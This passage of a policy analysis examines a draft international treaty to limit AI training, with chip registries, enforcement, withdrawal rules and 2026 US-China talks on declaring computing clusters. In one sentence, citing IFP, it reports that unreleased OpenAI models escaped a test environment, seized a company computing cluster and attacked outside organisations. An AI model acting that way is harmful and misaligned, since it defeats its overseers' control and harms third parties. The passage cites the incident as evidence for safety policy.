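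A company in a non-party state could still rent chips in a party state through the cloud. Inspectors would monitor those chips like any others, so the customer could not use them to exceed the training limits. The September 2025 treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website has the same rule. Both texts mention the stricter option of stopping non-parties from renting chips or even using AI models over the internet.

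The draft also encourages, but does not require, parties to watch non-parties with satellites and other national technical means. Scher and colleagues expect governments to do this anyway for their own security, and they consider an international body with its own spies unprecedented. Sites would be harder to find than in a party state, because only parties promise not to hide them from satellites, so a non-party could build a data centre under a factory roof without breaking any commitment.

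Informants could partly make up for the lack of declarations from states outside the treaty. The draft's asylum provision covers people who report violations and people who report any activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction, so an engineer from a non-party state could qualify.

### Whether access to chips is reason enough to join

Scher and colleagues see the right to own chips as a positive incentive to join. The argument runs as follows:

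1. Governments want AI chips for their economies and public services.
2. Nearly all AI chips come from states that would be parties.
3. Those states would refuse to sell to non-parties and could prevent smuggling.
4. A government can therefore get more computing power by joining and accepting inspectors than by staying out.

The second premise holds today if China joins the treaty. Scher and colleagues believe that only two or three plants run the TSMC process used to make most AI chips. China's own chip industry is the exception. Huawei accounted for 6% of AI chips in 2025. If it also accounted for 6% of new computing capacity, it added the equivalent of about 800,000 H100s that year, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in about a week.

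Monitors would track that production too if China joined the treaty. If it did not, the incentive would largely collapse, because China could supply itself and sell to other non-parties. China could also retaliate against chipmakers. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*, it controls 60% of the world's rare earth supplies and nearly all refining, and has used this position to pressure Japan and the United States.

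The smuggling of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents into China suggests that the third premise is weaker. But Chinese authorities have done little to help enforce American controls, and a treaty would give China a reason to stop the trade.

A perfect embargo would stop a non-party's stock of chips from growing, but the stock would shrink very slowly. At the failure rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a non-party that could not replace any chips would still have 98% of them after five years. Every large export before the treaty therefore weakens the incentive to join.

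Cloud rental also weakens the incentive to join the treaty. A government that only wants AI services for its hospitals and businesses can rent them without signing. It would lose control over its data and could lose access in a dispute, so some governments would still prefer their own chips. Banning rental to non-parties would increase the pressure to join but also give them a stronger reason to buy smuggled chips, which nobody could monitor.

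### Pax Silica

The United States already leads Pax Silica, a group of states that cooperate on the AI supply chain, which the State Department launched in December 2025. China is not a member. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes the group's aim as building a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China.

Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that they agreed to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour. The declaration mentions unauthorised technology transfers but not China, according to The Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations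 Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). It also proposes five working groups, including one on technology security, but does not specify how the signatories will carry out their commitments.

Two of the most important suppliers are not among the ten signatories. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists the Netherlands, where ASML makes its lithography machines, as a member of the group, but the country did not sign in November. Taiwan has only guest status, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. The declaration does not cover where chips are or what they may be used for, so it would not provide a register.

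Some of the group's practical work could still be useful to a treaty. The State Department has invited bids for a "Silicon Highway", a system that would verify cargo cryptographically and identify risky shipments, starting in Panama. Customs officers could use such a system to look for smuggled chips, wherever they were headed. But a group formed to compete with China would be an awkward basis for a treaty that needs China's help, and Chinese negotiators might well ask for a new group.

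### An American data centre in a Gulf state

American companies are building some of their largest foreign sites in the Gulf. Latitude Media's *trump called renewables a security threat* reports that Microsoft has committed $15.2 billion to AI infrastructure in the UAE and that xAI announced a 500 MW data centre in Saudi Arabia. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reports that the Emirati company G42 plans a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, with the first 200 MW due in 2026. The first 200 MW would support about 235,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's ratio of chips to power, and the full cluster would support nearly 1.2 million.

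Suppose an American company owns and runs a 200 MW site in a Gulf state that decides not to join the treaty. The MIRI draft makes each party responsible for clusters "within their jurisdiction" but does not specify whether that includes a company's property abroad. If it does, the United States must declare the site and open it to inspectors, though only the host government can let them in. Otherwise, the site does not appear in the registry.

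The United States could try to persuade the host to admit inspectors to that one site, or it could order the company to switch the chips off or ship them home. The host could resist either order. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that local law may let a government compel companies to hand over data or change their operations, and that a host gains leverage because relocation is so costly.

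The United States has leverage too. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, describes the region's plans as a huge bet on Nvidia. A host that seized the site would have 235,000 H100-equivalents but no legal source of more. A government that wants to become an exporter of AI services would lose more than it gained, though the seized chips might be enough for one that wants a single powerful model.

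If a local company such as G42 owned the chips, an order to an American operator would achieve less, and the United States would have to rely on conditions in its export licences. It could add a duty to accept future inspections to those licences now, before the chips leave. But Varghese, in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*, reports that exports have instead become easier through an upgrade in the UAE's export-control status. War on the Rocks describes American control over chips and data centres as a source of influence in the Gulf, but a fragile one unless the United States can enforce its conditions.

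### Taiwan

China would almost certainly refuse to let Taiwan sign a treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues describe an alternative modeled on Taiwan's IAEA inspections, in which Taiwan would declare itself bound by the treaty's principles and accept routine or challenge inspections.

The arrangement would have to override several of the draft's rules. Taiwan would formally be a non-party, so sales of chips and chipmaking machines to it would be denied by default, and TSMC could not replace its equipment. If Taiwan were instead treated as a party for trade, China could block the sale of a Dutch machine that TSMC had ordered, because each sale of AI chipmaking equipment needs the agreement of both Council members, one of which is China.

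Inspections would be just as delicate, because the rule that American and Chinese inspectors approve medium-sized training runs on site would bring Chinese officials into Taiwanese data centres. Negotiators could let American inspectors act for both sides in Taiwan, if China trusted their reports. They could also limit the arrangement to chip factories, where monitors would only need to count and track the chips that leave.

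In return, Taiwan would probably want a guarantee that China could not use the treaty as an excuse to attack it. The draft prohibits annexation, permanent occupation and the use of enforcement as a pretext for taking territory. But China would sit on the Council that judges whether an action broke these rules, and could veto a finding against itself.

### A state that withdraws

A party may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording the draft takes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft requires 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Convention. During that year the state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI. All its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment must be moved abroad to a place the Council approves, or made permanently inoperable.

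Scher and colleagues say these duties go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. They wanted to avoid a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT, after which UN sanctions failed to stop its weapons programme.

The registry would be especially useful when a state withdraws from the treaty. It would show which chips the state had on the day it gave notice, and inspectors could check each serial number as the chips left or were destroyed. If inspectors could not find 3% of the chips, the other parties would know while the inspectors were still in the country.

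A government that leaves the treaty because it wants powerful AI is the least likely to give up its chips. If it expelled the inspectors on the first day of its notice period, it would break the treaty, and the other parties would have to choose between sanctions and force. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about four months, well before the notice period ended.

The rule is even less realistic for the two leading powers. The United States would have to send away or destroy most of the world's AI computing capacity, and nobody could force it to. The main deterrent to the United States resuming training would be that China would resume as well.

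Scher and colleagues list stronger measures that they left out of the draft:

- American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's clusters.
- New chips could need regular approval from several parties to keep working.
- Parties could put important clusters in third countries, which would confiscate or destroy them if the owner withdrew.

All of these measures would take effect faster than an order to dismantle clusters. They would also give a rival or a host country power over a state's computing during any other dispute.

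### Protective Actions and the UN Charter

Article XII applies to any state that keeps working towards superintelligence, whether or not it is a party to the treaty. Except in emergencies, the other parties would first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, any party could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of clusters and military strikes on AI hardware.

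A party needs credible evidence that the target is developing superintelligence or is about to. The draft's definitions make this requirement easier to meet, because they presume that unauthorised development above the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. A non-party that trained a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, at three times the ceiling, would meet the definition.

The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must stop once the threat is gone. The party must publish the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions for ending it. Other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews each action afterwards.

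Scher and colleagues base this power on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. This argument is difficult to make because the Charter generally prohibits the use of force, and Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also act against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept force against a danger that is still developing. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to prevent a future nuclear weapon, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter, and a training run is further from an armed attack than a weapons reactor is.

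The drafters reply that superintelligence could kill everyone, and could arrive too quickly for states to wait until an attack is imminent in the usual sense. If governments shared that view, they might interpret self-defence more broadly. But the treaty alone could not change the law for states outside it, because a treaty does not bind a state without its consent, and the UN Charter prevails over the treaty where they conflict.

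The Security Council offers a sounder legal route, since it can authorise sanctions or force against any UN member. It imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after the country left the NPT. The United States and China, as permanent members, would presumably support a resolution to enforce their own treaty. They would still need seven more votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. The draft mentions an appeal to the Council but does not require the Council's approval for using force.

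### The danger of escalation

A promise not to retaliate binds only the treaty's parties, but the target of a strike may be a non-party with allies or nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues accept that Protective Actions are escalatory, but argue that stating the consequences openly makes deterrence more effective and force less likely to be needed. They also expect that an attacker could disable a data centre without much collateral damage. Brookings supports them on the feasibility of disabling a data centre, because losing cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline.

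The draft's precedents include the bombing of Iran's nuclear facilities by Israel and the United States in June 2025. By March 2026 the United States was at war with Iran, and Iranian drones had damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was a target because it supported American military and intelligence operations. A state whose clusters were attacked could respond in the same way, and the large data centres that the registry covers would be obvious targets.

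A lower training limit also leaves less time for milder measures. A non-party with 235,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 72 minutes, so sanctions could not stop the first such run. To prevent it, parties would have to act against the cluster before it had trained anything, which is the hardest case to justify under the Charter. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take the same cluster about seven weeks, long enough for a warning and perhaps a Security Council debate. Bombing the chips after a run had finished would not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere.

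### States without chips

Countries with few chips could object that the treaty would make their disadvantage permanent. They would need the Council's consent to build a chip industry, and they could not buy AI chips at all if they stayed outside the treaty. The NPT has long faced a similar complaint, because it allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids everyone else to acquire them.

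The MIRI draft is fairer than the NPT in one respect, because its training limits also apply to the United States and China. A small state that joined could own supervised chips but would have no say in the two-member Council. If the Council judged a Protective Action by Japan excessive, Japan could face sanctions, whereas the United States or China could veto any such judgement.

If the Council capped chip production at little more than the number needed for replacements, it would widen the inequality. Most replacements would go to the United States, which has most of the chips, and countries that started with none would compete for the small remainder. Negotiators could reserve part of each year's output for those countries. The two powers would give up little, and governments would have a reason to join besides the threat of an embargo.

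## Whether the United States and China would declare their largest clusters

A registry would need both the United States and China, which together have most of the world's AI chips, though it could work without many small states. The two governments discussed AI several times in 2026, covering testing, incidents and military use, but not where their chips are.

The largest clusters in the United States and China are the natural place to start a registry, because outsiders can already see many of them. Each government would have to weigh what it would learn from the other's list against what its own list would reveal.

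### The gap in computing power

Published estimates of the American advantage measure different things. IFP says the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, but cites only forthcoming work for the figure. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia this year and 2% next year.

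| What the estimate compares | American advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity added since 2022, by location | About 7 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power each country has access to | About 10 to 1 | IFP |
| Nvidia's production in 2026 against Huawei's | 25 to 1 | Analysis cited by Anthropic |
| Total production of AI computing power | 50–100 to 1 | IFP |

IFP's two figures imply that Chinese developers depend heavily on foreign chips. For every 100 units of computing power the United States has, China has about ten but produces only one or two, so 80–90% of what it uses must come from elsewhere. This estimate is rough because it compares the chips in use with current production. IFP lists four sources: legal sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200, smuggling, chips that foundries like TSMC make for possible Chinese front companies, and computing time rented abroad.

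Under a registry organised by territory, China would not declare clusters that its companies rent abroad. According to IFP, the White House has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best current Chinese model, on Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. Thailand would have to declare that cluster. If the two countries exchanged lists of only their domestic sites, the United States could receive an accurate Chinese list and still not learn where China's leading model was trained.

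The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips. IFP estimates that American models are about eight months ahead. It thinks tighter export controls and measures to stop Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models could extend the lead to more than two years.

### The case for declaring

The argument that both governments would declare their largest clusters has four premises:

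1. Each government fears that people could lose control of advanced AI.
2. Neither will restrain its own developers unless it can see that the other is doing the same.
3. To see that, it has to know where the other's large clusters are.
4. The largest sites are already public, so declaring them costs little.

American officials accept the first premise in part. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, has said they are meant to guard against shared risks. There is also recent evidence of the danger from the American company OpenAI, whose unreleased models, according to IFP, broke out of a test environment in July, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China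 should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Xi has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control. Chinese developers have been slower to act on such concerns. Anthropic, which competes with them, writes that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of last year. Some of the fear in China is about American AI. After Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". Such fear gives a government a reason to catch up, but not necessarily a reason to declare its clusters.

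The second premise is stronger, and it holds for both countries. If the United States paused alone, Chinese developers could soon close the eight-month gap. If China paused alone, it would fall further behind a rival with ten times its computing power. IFP adds that even the present lead could be fragile, because a spy could steal a finished model, and that cheaper training will eventually spread new capabilities widely.

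The third premise follows from the second if the restraint is a limit on training. Governments could instead agree on how to test models before release, which their officials are discussing now. Such an agreement would not require a list of clusters, but it would give neither side a way to find a model that the other had not submitted for testing.

The fourth premise is truer of the United States, where companies announce their sites, though Epoch AI has measured some Chinese ones too. But a list of sites that everyone knows about would give the government that receives it little new information. Its value would come from the official commitment, because a government that signed the list would in effect state that it has no other cluster of that size, and a single satellite image could prove it wrong.

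### The case against declaring

An attacker could use a register of sites to choose targets, and Iran's drone attacks on Amazon data centres in the Gulf have made this a practical concern. The objection is fairly weak for the largest clusters, since a government that can photograph a site from orbit already has its coordinates. It is stronger for a register that includes clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents, because an attacker could use it to find the smaller sites that would let a country recover from losing the large ones.

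India and Pakistan have dealt with the same worry about nuclear sites. Under a 1988 agreement, they promise not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of each installation's latitude and longitude every January since 1992, through several armed clashes. This shows that rivals will disclose targets in return for a promise not to attack them. It doesn't show that the lists are complete, because neither side inspects the other's sites.

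A declaration would tell China little about the size of the American lead, because Nvidia reports its sales and the large cloud companies report their spending. American officials might also object, even so, that it would reveal that lead. The United States would lose far more if the declaration led to a limit on training. IFP calls computing power "America's asymmetric advantage", and a limit that applied equally to both countries, which is the kind Trump is reluctant to accept, would make most of that advantage useless for training larger models.

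China would reveal more than the United States by declaring its clusters. If its list was short, American officials would conclude that export controls work and that China is weaker than it appears. If it was long, they would learn how many restricted chips China had obtained despite the controls, and serial numbers could expose the smuggling routes. Either result could lead to tighter controls, and China has a lot to lose from them. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who described the effect of access to American chips as "huge, really huge".

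A US bill, the Chip Security Act, may reduce the value of that secrecy. It would require AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. If Congress passes it, the United States could locate some of the newer chips in China without a Chinese declaration, but not Huawei's chips or those already sold.

The two countries already distrust each other, so each would also doubt the other's list. IFP points out that when both countries add to a shared risk but gain from continuing, each has an incentive to say it is managing the risk and then do nothing.

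Amodo replies that verification would let the two countries slow AI development together without having to trust each other. The company has an interest in that conclusion because it builds verification tools, which are still at the pilot stage. For the largest clusters, though, much of the checking can already be done by satellite.

### What each side would want in return

The United States would gain more from an exchange of lists alone, because it would learn about a less open country and could check whether its export controls were working, while China would gain more from a binding limit, which would stop a rival with ten times its computing power from using that advantage. Chinese negotiators therefore have little reason to provide a list without getting a limit or something else of value in return.

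Access to chips is the obvious incentive to offer China for declaring its clusters, but the United States has kept it out of the AI talks. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the US trade representative excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking machines from the talks, though they are the issue China has most consistently wanted to reopen. In the week of the November summit, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls, including those on chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent.

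The offer may also be losing value. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own. He thinks they are many years behind. If he is right, better chips would still be attractive, but each year of progress at Huawei would make China less willing to disclose information in exchange for them.

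### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and a fourth meeting is due in December. After the May summit in Beijing, Fudan University (2026) published an assessment that the meeting had moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue" and that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI were "promising". In July a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China was willing to work with the United States to carry out what the leaders had agreed on AI (Global Times, *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus*, 2026).

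On 20 September Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. He told reporters it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. He was describing a communication channel rather than a treaty, though an exchange of cluster lists would also fit his words.

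Xi came to the White House four days later. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he said that on AI the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", continue their dialogue on its risks and benefits, and jointly prevent its misuse.

At the summit, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up an incident channel, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The two governments will use the dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. The fact sheet does not define an incident. China's statement confirmed both agreements, according to ABC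 News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

In the same report, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as "an effort to make that stability more durable and institutionalized". A regular exchange of data between officials would fit that description, though he did not propose one.

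Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control". This position would rule out an international agency like the ISIA. A private exchange of lists between the two governments would be easier to reconcile with it, since no third party would hold the lists.

Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment in command. Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi said the two countries should step up their contacts, prevent AI risks and ensure people always control the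 technology, according to Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026).

The main result on AI was the understanding that humans must stay involved in major military decisions. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes the trip without mentioning a session of the new dialogue. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

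The official wording on AI published or quoted from these meetings does not mention declaring chips, clusters or data centres. This includes the Chinese accounts of Xi's remarks in September and November and the White House's description of the dialogue and the incident channel. The two governments could add the subject to the dialogue without a new agreement, since a mandate to discuss "risks and benefits" is broad enough to cover it.

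Both countries also stayed out of the Paris Call, the declaration on AI safety and security that France launched on 9 November. According to The Next Web, signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but the text sets no common limits on risk. The United States and China had agreed on a similar alert channel with each other six weeks earlier. Their absence suggests they are more willing to accept such duties towards each other than within a larger group, which is another reason to expect a bilateral exchange before a multilateral registry.

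### Pressure from the AI companies

The strongest public pressure for verification in the United States comes from people who build AI. On 28 July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies published a letter asking the government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They use "automated development" to mean AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems.

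The letter makes three claims: companies are close to fully automating this research, doing so would be seriously risky, and having the option to slow it down is a good response. IFP found empirical support for the first. It judged that the other two rest more on qualitative arguments but are plausible enough to justify preparation. The signatories asked for the ability to slow the research down, not an immediate pause, and the letter leaves open whether governments should declare their clusters.

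Several company leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, have said they would support managing the pace of development. In November Amodei announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). The AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Outsiders cannot verify the delay because they have no right to check what Anthropic's chips are doing.

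Six months earlier, in its May essay, Anthropic had argued for extending the American lead. It said it was essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of China's government, which it said could use powerful AI for repression and military advantage. It asked for tighter export controls and hoped for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It supported talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thought they would be most productive if the United States was far ahead.

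The two positions are compatible. A country with a long lead can slow down without losing it, while in a close race companies feel pressure to skip safety work and governments hesitate to regulate. IFP makes the same argument. But Chinese officials are likely to see American companies asking for joint restraint while also asking their government to cut China's supply of chips. A wider gap would also give China more reason to hide its compute. Cutting the chip supply makes American negotiators more comfortable, but it could make China less likely to declare its clusters.

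### Preparing verification through the dialogue

IFP proposes using the new dialogue to prepare for an agreement without committing either side to one. The two governments would first develop common guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research. A precedent is the 2024 Seoul summit, where American and Chinese companies both signed a set of safety commitments. Officials would also discuss which verification technologies to use and in what setting, such as whether the two countries would audit each other or let a third party do it.

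Such talks would not reveal any sites or change export controls, so neither government would have to give up much to begin. They would also save time later because the two sides would already have argued about meters, inspectors and secrets. IFP admits that foreign governments may distrust verification tools that the US government helped to develop. It suggests letting those governments take part in the research or at least observe it, but considers speed more important than winning their support at the start.

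IFP also notes that American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of computing power in third countries, and recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on verification. In a first exchange of lists, the United States and China could each include the large foreign clusters that their companies own or rent. The lists would then cover Moonshot's chips in Thailand and American data centres in the Gulf without waiting for the host countries to join.

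### The staged path in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues describe a gradual route to the agreement they propose. The two governments would begin with voluntary statements, next confidentially disclose the locations and capacities of their data centres each year, and only then accept binding limits.

A government would give up almost nothing by making a voluntary statement, and it could leave out whatever it liked. Such statements would still have some use as practice, because officials would have to decide how to count chips and sites. If each country published its own total in H100-equivalents, analysts could compare it with the public estimates and ask about the difference.

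The registry would begin with the annual disclosure. This would reveal much less than the register in the full agreement, because it would list locations and capacities but not serial numbers. China could declare a building full of smuggled chips without showing who had sold them. Keeping the disclosure confidential would also help both leaders at home, since neither would have to defend publishing a list of their country's most valuable computing sites.

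If computing capacity keeps tripling each year, an annual list would omit two-thirds of it by the time the next update was due. Annual updates would be too infrequent for enforcing a limit, but they may be acceptable while there is no limit. The governments could shorten the interval to the draft's 90 days once limits took effect.

The two governments would also have to decide how large a cluster must be to go on the first lists. A threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents would include Colossus 2, which has more than ten times that many, but exclude Huawei's site at Horinger, which has 78,000. The United States could end up with a long list and China with a very short one, which would be hard to present to Congress as a fair exchange. A threshold of 10,000 would include Horinger. Each government could instead declare its ten largest sites, which would make the lists equally long and avoid an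 argument about the threshold.

Binding limits are the hardest stage, and the path includes no clear way to reach them from the previous stage. The United States could take the information in China's first lists and then decline to negotiate a limit. Chinese negotiators can foresee this, so they would probably insist on a date for talks about limits, or a promise that the United States would not use the lists to tighten export controls. American negotiators would find that promise difficult to make, because the officials who enforce those controls would badly want the information.

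### What would show movement

The clearest sign that the United States and China would declare their largest clusters would be a joint announcement that they had exchanged first lists of them, even if the lists stayed secret. Outsiders could confirm the exchange, as they can with the lists India and Pakistan exchange every January. It would also be the first time either country had accepted a duty to tell the other where its chips are.

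As a smaller first step, the two sides could add computing power or verification to the agenda of the Super Intelligence Dialogue, or agree to use the incident channel to give notice of very large training runs. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for what they call a relationship of "strategic stability". A mention of data centres in that plan would be significant, unlike another statement that humans must control AI, a commitment both leaders have already made without declaring any sites.

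The United States and China are unlikely to declare their largest clusters soon. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts warn the new curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal could test the thaw between the two countries. In Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), consultant George Chen expects both sides to start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, and to build trust from there. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027.
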